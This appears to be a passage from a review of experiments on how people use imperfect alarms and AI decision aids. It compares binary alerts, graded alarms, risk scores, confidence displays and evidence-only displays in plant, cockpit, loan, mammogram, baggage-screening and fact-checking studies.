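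Suppose the system gives 68 alerts, of which 29 are true. At those response rates, someone with the binary alert would miss about 9 faults and make 27 needless repairs. Someone with the graded alarm would make about half as many needless repairs, 13, but would still miss 10 or 11 faults.

Raw data improved people's decisions about alerts with both binary and graded alarms. Checking the data lowered performance on the second task only with the binary alarm. Graded alarms combined with raw data gave the best results overall, probably because people can act on red alarms at once and check the data only for yellow ones.

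This advantage seems to depend on how easily people can check the raw data. In a follow-up study, *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) made the raw data harder to access and found no benefit of graded alarms over binary ones. Designers therefore can't assume that adding a yellow light will help if the evidence is still several screens away.

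*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) reports that graded alarms also helped students in a simulated nuclear control room. Sixty students regulated water flow and temperature while receiving alarms about two possible faults, a broken steam line and a ruptured tube in a steam generator. When they responded to an alarm, the instrument readings for that fault opened. If the steam line had broken, the readings for the tube could be misleading.

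The binary alarms were right half the time. In the graded version, "alarm" was right 90% of the time and "warning" 10%. The researchers scored how well participants told real faults from false alerts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the steam line, participants' decisions to respond scored 0.92 with graded alarms and 0.47 with binary ones. A score near chance is expected with the binary alarms, because they didn't indicate which alerts were more likely to be real.

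The final diagnosis is a better test, because participants could consult the readings before making it. For the steam line, the score was 0.97 with graded alarms and 0.92 with binary ones. For the tube, it was 0.76 with graded alarms and 0.66 with binary ones. Graded alarms helped more with the tube when its readings could mislead, so the alarm level served as a second source of evidence.

But the levels also led participants to see fewer of the instrument readings, because they tended not to respond to warnings. If they skipped the readings for the steam line, they didn't know whether the line had broken, which made the tube alarm harder to judge. The binary alarm prompted more checks, some of which helped with a different decision.

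### More levels, or a better threshold?

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested whether four alarm levels are better than three or two, using 44 students in the chemical plant task without access to raw data. For every 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty, all three systems gave 68 alerts. In the four-level system, red alerts were right 88% of the time, amber alerts 50% and yellow alerts 18%. The fourth level was a green light.

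The error counts below are calculated from the average responses and the reliability of each level, assuming that participants couldn't tell true from false alerts within a level. The last column shows the fewest total errors a person could expect with a fixed policy for each level, such as obeying red and ignoring yellow.

| System | Alerts that participants responded to | Needless repairs | Faults ignored despite an alert | Fewest errors possible |
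|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 | 29 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 9 | 9 | 17 |

In the experiment, participants made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer again with four. The improvement came from a drop in needless repairs. Misses did not differ significantly, although a fall from 13 to 9 would be hard to detect with about 15 people per group.

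In this calculation, the fourth level does not improve the best possible result, but it helps people get closer to it. With three levels, participants responded to almost a quarter of the yellow warnings, most of which were false. With four, they ignored nearly all the yellow warnings and accepted most of the amber ones, in effect treating the four levels as a binary alert with a higher threshold.

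A binary alert with a higher threshold might do just as well. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared three- and four-level alarms with two binary alerts, a liberal one with a low threshold and a conservative one that needed stronger evidence. Person and system together told faults from non-faults better with the four-level alarm or the conservative alert than with the liberal alert, but not with the three-level alarm. The conservative alert also led to the fewest misses overall, even though the alert itself missed more events than any of the other systems.

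The numbers from the 44-student experiment show how this can happen. Suppose a conservative binary alert sounds only where the four-level system would show red or amber. It sounds 34 times, and 23 of those alerts (about 68%) are correct. It does not sound for the other 7 faulty containers. But people obeyed nearly all the alarms in the 70% group of the first experiment, and if they did the same here, those 7 would be almost the only misses. The liberal alert fails to sound for only 1 faulty container, but people ignore it for another 13, so they miss 14 in total.

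A higher threshold therefore helps only if the lower one has already led people to ignore true alerts. If people check or obey every alert, raising the threshold makes them miss faults they would have found. Zirk and colleagues' result supports Sorkin and Woods's argument that designers should choose a threshold for the person and the system together.

### Why three levels did not help pilots

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found no general benefit of three alert levels over two. They ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots simulated flying by using a joystick to keep a cursor on a target, while a display in the corner of the screen showed nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to pick out those that would come within three miles of their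 own.

The binary alert turned the border of the display red or announced "conflict". The graded alert added a third level for close calls, shown by an amber border or announced as "traffic". Overall, the pilots were neither faster nor more accurate with the graded alert. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7% higher with it. In the second, they were less accurate with it when tracking was difficult. Its main advantage was that pilots in the first experiment responded faster when tracking was easy.

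One explanation is that these levels did little to separate true alerts from false ones. The percentages in this table come from the reliabilities and event counts in each paper.

| Experiment | Binary alerts correct | Top-level alerts correct | Middle-level alerts correct | Benefit of three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk | 43% | 88% | 29% | Fewer needless repairs |
| Ragsdale and colleagues | 50% | 90% | 10% | Better diagnosis |
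| Wickens and Colcombe, first experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% | None overall |
| Wickens and Colcombe, second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% | None overall |

In the plant and the control room, a red alarm was about twice as reliable as a binary alert. In the cockpit task it was hardly more reliable, so the pilots had little to gain from paying attention to the alert level. The amber alerts marked close calls, which are the cases that a pilot finds hardest to judge by eye. The traffic display was always visible, so a pilot could check an alert with a glance.

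The binary alert in the cockpit was also right more than 70% of the time, so there was little cry-wolf effect for the extra level to reduce. Each experiment had only 12 pilots, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the results in the table are consistent with the theoretical point that a graded output helps people catch errors only if its levels distinguish the system's right calls from its wrong ones.

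### When the alarm stays silent

Most of these graded alarms could not help participants catch faults that the system missed. In the plant and the nuclear control room, the extra levels split the alerts into finer grades but did not change the green light. A participant looking for a missed fault had to search the containers the system had approved.

People rarely questioned a green light that was usually right. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where nobody could check the containers, the 10%, 30% and 50% groups all let practically every green-lit container through. In the second experiment, the 10% group, whose green lights were right 98% of the time, checked practically none of the green-lit containers. The 30% group, whose green lights were right 93% of the time, checked about 40% of them. The alarm missed about one faulty container per block in the 10% group and three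 or four in the 30% group.

So a few misses were enough to make people check green lights when they had time. In the fourth experiment, with the extra coolant task, the 30% group checked only about 9% of its green lights. The 70% group checked only about 30%, even though more than a quarter of its green lights were wrong.

The 10% group left green lights unchecked even though a check took only eight seconds and always gave the right answer. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the absence of a sepsis alert was about as reliable as those green lights. If nurses behave like the 10% group, they will catch few of the AI's misses by choosing to check unflagged patients.

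False alarms did not make participants trust the green light less. The 10% group relied on it completely, even though nine in ten of the alarms they received were false. This supports Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. However, Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments in which false alarms weakened both, and they did not design their own study to settle the question.

*Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) studied misses alone by using alarms that never sounded falsely. In this engine-gauge experiment, described earlier, students also had to keep a cursor on target and manage fuel. Each of the three ten-minute blocks had 16 faults. The alarm missed 1, 2, 4 or 5 of the 16, depending on the group, and a control group had no alarm. The researchers told participants that the alarm was imperfect but not how imperfect, and gave no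 feedback when a participant overlooked a fault.

Students with the worst alarm still adapted, spending more time looking at the gauges with each block. The increase came only when no alarm was on, as expected if misses affect reliance and not compliance. Students whose alarm missed only 1 or 2 faults per block looked at the gauges relatively little throughout.

Over the whole session, students and their alarm together caught 91% of all faults with the worst alarm and 96% with the best, compared with 73% for the control group. The differences between the four alarm groups were not statistically significant, so the extra monitoring seems to have made up for much of the worst alarm's weakness. But it also hurt those students' tracking, which was the best of any group in the first block and then got worse while the other groups improved.

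Even without feedback, the students estimated their alarm's reliability fairly well. On average, those with the worst alarm put it at 67% (the true figure was 69%), and those with the best alarm put it at 87% (the true figure was 94%). The students with the best alarm underrated it but still looked at the gauges less.

A very reliable alarm may leave people poorly prepared for its rare misses. Onnasch and colleagues cite a study by Bailey and Scerbo in which alarms were 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. People with more reliable alarms caught fewer of the misses, even after several long sessions. However, a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon, which Onnasch and colleagues also cite, found that a person and automation together did better when the automation was more reliable. Below about 70% reliability, they did worse than a person alone. Designers should not make an alarm less reliable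 to keep people alert, because the extra errors usually outweigh the extra vigilance.

Lowering the alert threshold also reduces misses but causes more false alarms. In their first cockpit experiment, Wickens and Colcombe set the binary alert to make as many misses as false alarms. In the second, with 12 other pilots, it made four false alarms for every miss. The second group was far better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89, and also tracked more accurately. The researchers could not fully explain why the groups differed so much. The alert itself was also slightly better in the second experiment.

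This seems to contradict Zirk and colleagues, who found the fewest misses with a high threshold. But even the cockpit alert with the lower threshold was right about 70% of the time, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to alerts that are mostly false. A low threshold helps as long as people still take the alerts seriously.

### Differences from real workplaces

The participants were students, including the student pilots, and one research group in Berlin ran most of the experiments. A plant operator with years of experience may know which alarms tend to be false under which conditions, while the students knew only the alarm's overall reliability. The sessions were also short. Onnasch and colleagues suspect that people could not keep up the extra monitoring for much longer than the 30 minutes their experiment lasted.

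Events were frequent in these experiments. Even the 10% group had five faulty containers in every 100, and students monitoring the engine gauges had more than one fault a minute. Where real events are much rarer, as in baggage screening or air traffic control, people have fewer chances to notice that a system misses some of them.

The raw data in the plant removed all doubt, which a patient's chart seldom does. Manzey and colleagues do not establish how informative raw data must be before people use it as readily as their participants did. If checks often leave supervisors uncertain, they might go back to simply obeying or ignoring alerts.

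Most participants also knew how reliable their alarm was, from the buzzer during practice and from being told the exact figures. A hospital rarely has such figures for its own patients, and a nurse may not learn until days later, if at all, that an unflagged patient had sepsis. The students who monitored engine gauges adapted without feedback, but a fault in their task was visible on a dial for ten seconds.

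Finally, responding to an alarm in the simulated plant took a single click. In a real plant, it might mean stopping production, and on a hospital ward it might mean calling a doctor and starting antibiotics. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that people may have obeyed reliable alarms so readily because it took so little effort. A supervisor who faces an hour of work after each alert has more incentive to check the evidence first, but also more incentive to conclude that the alert is false.

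## Experiments comparing yes-or-no advice with risk scores

The alarms in the previous section had at most four levels, so those experiments reveal little about a full risk score. In theory, a supervisor who weighs evidence correctly does at least as well with the score as with a binary alert. The strongest evidence for the alert comes from *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), in which loan specialists made better decisions when the same AI gave them a binary alert instead of a risk score.

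### How less information can improve a decision

A hypothetical bank employee has to approve or deny loans. Approving a bad loan and denying a good one are equally harmful, so she should approve whenever the chance of repayment is above 50%. Because the AI has already taken everything in the application into account, she can do no better than follow its score. But she also trusts her own reading, so she averages her estimate with the AI's.

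With a binary alert, a reviewer learns only whether an applicant's score is above 50%. If she knows that scores above 50% average 80%, she will use 80% as the AI's estimate for every applicant whose score is above 50%.

| Applicant | AI's score | Her own estimate | Her conclusion with the score | Her conclusion with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% | 47.5%, deny | 57.5%, approve |
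| B | 90% | 35% | 62.5%, approve | 57.5%, approve |
| C | 95% | 15% | 55%, approve | 47.5%, deny |

She should approve all three. The alert leads her to approve A, because it groups A's weak score with much stronger ones. But it also leads her to wrongly deny C, because she can no longer see C's very high score. The alert therefore helps overall only if there are more applicants like A than like C.

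Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that for anyone who misweighs the evidence, a designer who knew that person's own estimate in each case could always choose a binary message that beats the full score. The proof assumes that a higher score never makes the person less willing to approve, and that when she learns only a range of scores, her belief falls somewhere among those she would have held for the individual scores in it.

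The designer does not need to know why people misweigh the evidence. The employee might distrust computers, or she might double-count facts that the AI has already used. The double-counting supervisor in the theory section also did slightly better with an alert than with a score.

### Where the threshold belongs

In practice, designers do not know each person's private estimate, so they need one threshold for everyone. Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend the repayment chance at which the AI would switch between rejecting and approving a loan if it decided alone. If a bad loan loses L and a good loan gains G, that threshold is L/(L + G), or 50% when L and G are equal.

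Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% has two effects. It changes the advice from "yes" to "no" for applicants who score in between, even though they will probably repay. It also makes a "yes" more convincing and a "no" less so, which changes how often people follow the advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong expect this second effect to be small, because few people are close to undecided about whether to follow the advice. If so, and if the cases in which people follow the advice resemble the rest, the best threshold is close to the score at which the AI would switch its own decision.

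The effect may not be small for rare events. Suppose that on the invented sepsis ward, a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless treatment. The AI alone would treat anyone whose chance of sepsis was above 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the two-observer model, an alert at that threshold would sound for about 185 of the 1,000 patients, only 43 of whom would have sepsis. In the alarm experiments, many people ignored alarms this unreliable when they could not check them. A higher threshold might therefore work better, as it did for Zirk and colleagues.

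### The loan experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. After ten practice decisions without AI, they made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order.

The applications listed the size of the loan, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. The AI had all of this information and more. Before they started, the specialists learned how often applicants repaid and how well the AI performed. They earned 10 cents for each correct approval or denial, so the best threshold under the theory was 50%. Two other alerts, at 30% and 70%, served as placebos to test whether any simple message would help.

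| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Risk score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

Experienced specialists working alone were only slightly more accurate than a rule of approving every applicant, which would have been right 66% of the time. With the alert set at a 50% threshold, they were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the risk score and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. Their accuracy with the risk score was not significantly better than with no AI.

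People did about as well with the placebo alerts as with no AI, which shows that the threshold matters and not just the simpler format. So a hospital can't assume it will get the same benefit if it sets its threshold to limit the number of alerts or copies one from another hospital. It also can't simply ask staff to choose the threshold, because many of the specialists picked one above 50% when they could set their own.

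The 4-point advantage over the score is uncertain. Adjusting for which applications each person happened to see reduces it to about 3 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 6 points.

Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% alert, about 3 seconds (7%) less than with the score. The saving is small, and Dreyfuss and Hoong note that they did not design the study to detect differences in time. Many specialists also preferred less information than the score gave. When offered a choice at the end, 45 wanted a binary alert and 35 wanted no AI, while 69 wanted the score.

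The specialists' own estimates show why the alert worked. With the score, they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. With the alert at 50%, they generally followed it when their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between 40% and 90%, and overrode it outside that range. The alert helped mainly by leading them to approve creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have denied.

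### Better decisions, but perhaps fewer errors caught

Those results measure overall accuracy, not how many of the AI's errors the specialists caught. Someone who followed the AI on every application would have been right 82% of the time, more often than the specialists in any condition, but would have caught none of its errors.

Accuracy fell below 82% because the specialists overturned more correct AI calls than wrong ones. The difference was about 12 per 100 applications with the score and 8 with the alert, so the alert helped by reducing the net harm from overrides.

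The number of AI errors participants caught depends on which calls they overrode. If they were equally likely to override correct and wrong calls, they overrode about 19% of each with the score and 13% with the alert. On that assumption, they made better decisions with the alert but caught fewer of the AI's errors.

The specialists had little chance of doing better, because they knew nothing useful that the AI did not. Dreyfuss and Hoong found that once the AI's score was known, a specialist's own estimate did not help predict repayment. A score near 50% meant that the AI's prediction was uncertain, but even a prediction made with 55% confidence is more likely to be right than wrong, so the best policy was to follow the AI every time.

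Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that such cases are becoming more common as AI systems take in more kinds of data, while legal liability keeps a human in charge of the final decision. They cite a radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz as another case where human and AI information overlap. But a nurse who sees that a patient has become confused may know something that is not yet in the record. If she double-counts the information in the chart, an alert might still help her, but it wouldn't show which of the AI's calls were close enough for her observation to overturn.

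When Dreyfuss and Hoong published these results, they were already running further experiments in which people have information the AI lacks, such as an interview. They also report that, in a fact-checking task, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from reducing an AI's score to coarser categories.

### The wording of an alert, and the meaning of silence

People may respond differently to two binary displays that carry the same information. Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this in *The message matters* using mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Participants saw only a short message beside the image, whereas older software marks suspicious areas on the image itself.

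In four experiments, a total of 152 non-experts each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added. The simulated AI flagged 20 of those 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images, so only 18% of its alerts were correct, while 95% of the images it did not flag were normal. Participants knew that the AI made mistakes but not how often.

| | Message on flagged images only | Message on every image |
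|---|---|---|
| Definite wording | "Cancer Present" or nothing | "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent" |
| Cautious wording | "Cancer Likely" or nothing | "Cancer Likely" or "Cancer Not Likely" |

Across the four experiments, participants missed more cancers when the AI had not flagged them, and raised more false alarms when it had flagged a normal image. Patterson and Kunar call this over-reliance, but the ideal supervisor in the two-observer model would show the same pattern. None of the experiments had a condition without AI, so they can't show whether participants did worse than they would have alone.

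Participants missed more cancers when every image carried a message than when only flagged images did, and the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was also wider. Yet a blank space gave participants the same information as "Cancer Absent", since they knew which messages the system could give. An explicit all-clear seems to have discouraged them from searching, as Patterson and Kunar had predicted. If the same is true on a hospital ward, a green "low sepsis risk" label could lead staff to miss more cases than no label would.

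The definite wording also widened the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers, but the version with "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others led to the fewest misses overall. This is possible because the AI flagged 20 of the 30 cancers. A message that people take seriously helps them with those 20 and can hurt them only with the other 10. If the AI had caught fewer cancers, this version might not have led to the fewest misses.

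The result for wording is less certain than the result for silence. In the experiment that showed "Cancer Likely" or nothing, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this, and it did not happen when "Cancer Likely" appeared alongside "Cancer Not Likely". A different group of people saw each of the four displays, so some of the differences in results may come from differences between the groups.

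### Grading the silences as well as the alerts

Most of the graded alarms in the previous section had several levels of alert but only one green light. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested an alarm that divided both the alert and the green light into levels. Graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which were in 30% of the bags. The binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases.

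The simulated AI was right about 70%, 80% or 90% of bags, depending on the group. At 90%, 100 bags would produce these messages:

| Alarm | Message | Bags with a forbidden item | Bags without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Danger | 27 | 7 |
| Binary | Safe | 3 | 63 |
| Graded | Danger | 24 | 3 |
| Graded | Warning | 3 | 4 |
| Graded | Possible safe | 2 | 7 |
| Graded | Safe | 1 | 56 |

In theory, the graded alarm should make misses much easier to catch. It puts two of the AI's three misses among nine "Possible safe" bags, while the binary alarm puts all three among 66 "Safe" bags.

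The students in the 90% group nevertheless did worse with the graded alarm than with the binary one. Their average sensitivity (d′) with the graded alarm was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the AI alone. With the binary alarm, their sensitivity was about 11% higher than the AI's. At 70% and 80% reliability, the difference between the two alarms was not statistically significant.

Zhou suggests that when an AI is nearly always right, extra levels add confusion and little useful information. The table does not support the claim that they add little useful information, at least for misses. Perhaps the students gained little from knowing where to look because they had to inspect every bag anyway and had up to nine seconds for each. The uncertain messages also appeared on images that were harder to search, so students may have known where an error was likely and still failed to find it.

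The sample is too small to settle the matter. Of the 21 students who took part, Zhou analysed 18, only six at each level of reliability. Zhou explains only one of the three exclusions, that of a student who was less accurate than the AI. Yet students in the 90% reliability group also had a lower average d′ than the AI when they used the graded alarm.

The full text of *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* reports no significant overall difference between the binary and graded alarms (F = 0.93), but the abstract on the publisher's website reports a significant one (F = 10.88). Both report that the effect of alarm type depended on the AI's reliability, and that performance with the graded alarm fell at 90% reliability.

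This fits part of the earlier pattern, in which graded alarms helped where binary alerts were right half the time or less, but not where they were right more than 70% of the time. In the 90% group here, 79% of binary alerts were correct. At 70% reliability, half were correct, but the graded version separated correct alerts from false ones less clearly than the plant's alarm did. In the graded version, "Danger" was right 69% of the time and "Warning" 41%.

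### Confidence shown as a number or a colour

Many AI systems recommend one of several options, such as a diagnosis or a reply to a customer. A designer can show only the recommendation or also show the AI's confidence in each option.

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people online to identify plants and animals in 32 pictures, choosing from six labels. Participants answered once on their own, then saw the labels in the order that an image-recognition AI ranked them and answered again. Half of the participants also saw a percentage and a coloured bar for each label, from green for high confidence to red for low.

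Participants were right 36% of the time on their own, 52% after seeing the AI's ranking without the percentages, and 57% after seeing it with them. The AI's first choice was right 59% of the time. The percentages helped significantly with plants, which participants knew less about, but not with animals.

The numbers therefore improved accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the loan experiment, because the two experiments made different comparisons. The loan experiment compared the score with a clear yes or no, based on the best threshold. This one compared the numbers with a ranking that did not show how far the first label was ahead of the second.

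On average, people who saw the percentages came closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't exceed it. They may simply have accepted its first choice more often, so the improvement doesn't show that they caught more of its errors. The percentages also seemed to affect how sure people felt. People who rated their own knowledge highly were more confident in their answers when no percentages were shown, but confidence hardly depended on self-rated knowledge when they were. Self-rated knowledge was a poor guide to accuracy anyway.

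In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) looked at cases where the AI was wrong. They asked 104 people to act as customer service agents for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight standard replies. One group saw a number between 0 and 1 beside each reply, and the other saw a green, yellow or red traffic light. For two of the emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the right reply second.

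The two displays had opposite effects on those two emails.

| AI's number and colour for the wrong reply | AI's number and colour for the right reply | Correct answers with numbers | Correct answers with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

In the first case, the colours made a difference in degree look like a difference in category, so the right reply looked bad. In the second, both replies were yellow, so people had to decide for themselves. The numbers always ranked one reply above the other, and a third of the people who saw them chose the wrong answer. The position of the boundary between colours can therefore matter as much as the choice between colours and numbers, as the threshold did in the loan experiment.

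Two emails are very little evidence, and one may have been harder than the other. Markus and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the first of the two was the fourth or the sixth email. The numerical display had the advantage on both, so this inconsistency does not affect the direction of the result. Participants found the two displays about equally demanding.

### Did the person know something the AI did not?

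The loan experiment suggests comparing these studies by whether the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone. If they are, the person must be adding something. If they are less accurate, the person may have nothing to add, or may have useful information but use it badly.

| Study | AI alone | Person with AI | Display that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Hoong | 82% correct | 70% with the score, 74% with the alert at 50% | Alert |
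| Subramanian and colleagues | 59% correct | 52% with the ranking, 57% with percentages as well | Percentages |
| Markus and colleagues | 80% correct | 92% with numbers, 91% with traffic lights | Depended on the email |
| Zhou, 70% group | d′ of 1.05 | d′ of about 1.8 with the binary alarm | No significant difference |
| Zhou, 90% group | d′ of 2.56 | d′ of about 2.8 with the binary alarm, 1.87 with the graded one | Binary alarm |

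In the first two studies, people did worse than the AI alone, and the better display brought them closer to its accuracy. In the customer service task, people read the emails and corrected most of the AI's mistakes with either display. The students who searched bags also contributed some judgment of their own when they used the binary alarm. Mammogram readers could see the image as well as the message, but that study didn't test a score, so its results don't show whether finer information would have helped.

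None of the studies in which people clearly improved on the AI compared a binary alert with a full risk score. The evidence that an alert can beat a score therefore comes from a task where people should never have overruled the AI. It is still unclear whether an alert can beat a score for a bedside nurse, whose own observations may sometimes be a better guide than the AI's score.

A score can also mislead someone who does have information of her own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that this can happen even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Such a score is right on average across all users, but it may be wrong for one who has seen a particular sign.

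Suppose an AI estimates the chance that a patient needs an operation, and a surgeon then examines the patient. At each score below, she is worried about half of the patients. The middle columns show how many of them need the operation.

| AI's score | When she is not worried | When she is worried | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

For patients the surgeon is worried about, a higher score means a lower chance that they need the operation. This could happen if a score of 70% already reflects the sign that worries her but a score of 60% does not. If the operation is worthwhile only when the chance is above 85%, she should operate on the worrying patient who scores 60% and not on the one who scores 70%. Any rule that treats a higher score as a stronger reason to operate will get at least one of them wrong. To use the score well, she would have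 to know which signs it already reflects, and neither an alert nor a score shows her that.

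## Experiments that show evidence without the AI's verdict

An AI could give the supervisor the facts it found, instead of an alert or a score, and leave the judgement to her. The facts take longer to read, and she doesn't see the AI's verdict, which is often right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this tradeoff at Google DeepMind with people who checked whether sentences written by an AI were true.

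### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The participants, called raters, were hired online and had no special skill in fact-checking, but they could search the web.

Their assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned from them, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict.

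In the paper's sample display, the assistant is 95% confident that strawberries provide a significant share of a person's daily vitamin C. It reasons that they contain 58.8 mg per 100 g and that a person needs 40 mg a day. One of the quotations below the reasoning gives a range of 5 to 50 mg. The verdict may well be right, but raters will learn that the amount varies tenfold only if they read the quotations.

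The assistant was correct on 87.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average unaided rater. But it was correct on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The main comparison used these 280 sentences because they are the cases an organisation would most want a person to check.

Ten separate groups of about 72 people worked under different conditions. One group had no assistance, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw a "debate" of two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. All the assisted groups read warnings that the AI could be wrong. The table shows the conditions with the clearest results.

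| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict | Better | No significant change | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No significant change |
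| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | Worse | No significant change |
| Debate | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% overall for unaided raters, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

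Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. It also significantly outperformed both the debate and a verdict with a confidence figure. Its lead over the display with evidence, reasoning and verdict was not statistically significant. Those two displays differ more clearly in the errors they cause than in overall accuracy.

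### Catching errors or agreeing more often

Each sentence had only two possible labels, so a rater who was correct when the AI was wrong had in effect caught its error. These counts, calculated from the percentages above, show what an average rater would do with all 280 sentences. The last column is the rater's sensitivity (d′) in telling the AI's wrong verdicts from its right ones.

| Display | AI errors caught (of about 111) | Correct verdicts contradicted (of about 169) | d′ |
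|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 68 | 49 | 0.85 |
| Search results and evidence | 71 | 35 | 1.18 |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 50 | 24 | 0.95 |

Seeing only the evidence made raters better at telling the AI's errors from its correct verdicts, even though they never saw those verdicts. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict mainly made raters agree with the AI more often. They agreed with 11 more of its correct verdicts, but also with 21 more of its errors.

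Jain and colleagues apply the strict definition of overreliance to groups, so a group overrelies if it does worse with the assistant than without it when the AI is wrong. By this definition, showing a verdict with reasoning or a confidence figure caused overreliance. The effect of showing only a verdict was not statistically significant.

A longer output can therefore mislead raters more than a short one. Perhaps raters who see only a verdict feel they still have work to do, while several paragraphs with numbered sources look like finished research. The full display contained the same kind of quotations as the evidence-only display, but in the sample they came below the reasoning and the verdict, so a rater could reach a conclusion before reading them.

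The bare verdict may still have done some harm. The paper reports only that the p-value for its effect was above 0.054, where the usual cut-off is 0.05. The estimated effect on the cases the AI got wrong was less than half that of the verdict with evidence and reasoning.

Evidence can remain useful when the verdict is wrong because an AI can find the right page and misread it. Jain and colleagues sorted cases by the final verdict rather than by the quality of the quotations, so their result doesn't show what happens when the evidence is misleading. Software also checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so raters saw irrelevant or unreliable sources but no invented ones.

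Raters who saw only the raw search results took longer than any other group and did no better than unaided raters. The AI therefore helped by picking out a few relevant sentences, even if the conclusion it drew from them was unreliable.

The debate display also did not help, although it caused no overreliance. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and raters may have ignored it. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate as a method.

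In a further test, raters were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters offered the bonus were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% without the offer. Raters offered the bonus still relied too much on the display with reasoning and verdict. The offer reduced the advantage of evidence over no assistance to 3.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Evidence may help most when people would otherwise not check carefully enough.

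### Evidence for the doubtful cases

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If raters' accuracy stayed at the rates in the table, those who saw the reasoning and verdict would be more accurate overall than those who saw only evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that raters were more accurate with some other displays than with evidence alone at higher levels of AI confidence, but at those levels the AI alone was more accurate than any group of raters.

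They therefore let the AI decide the confident cases and used the majority vote of human raters for the other 280. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3% with unaided raters, and to 91.3% with raters who saw evidence. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it. People from earlier runs could also take part in the 91.3% run, so practice may explain part of the gain.

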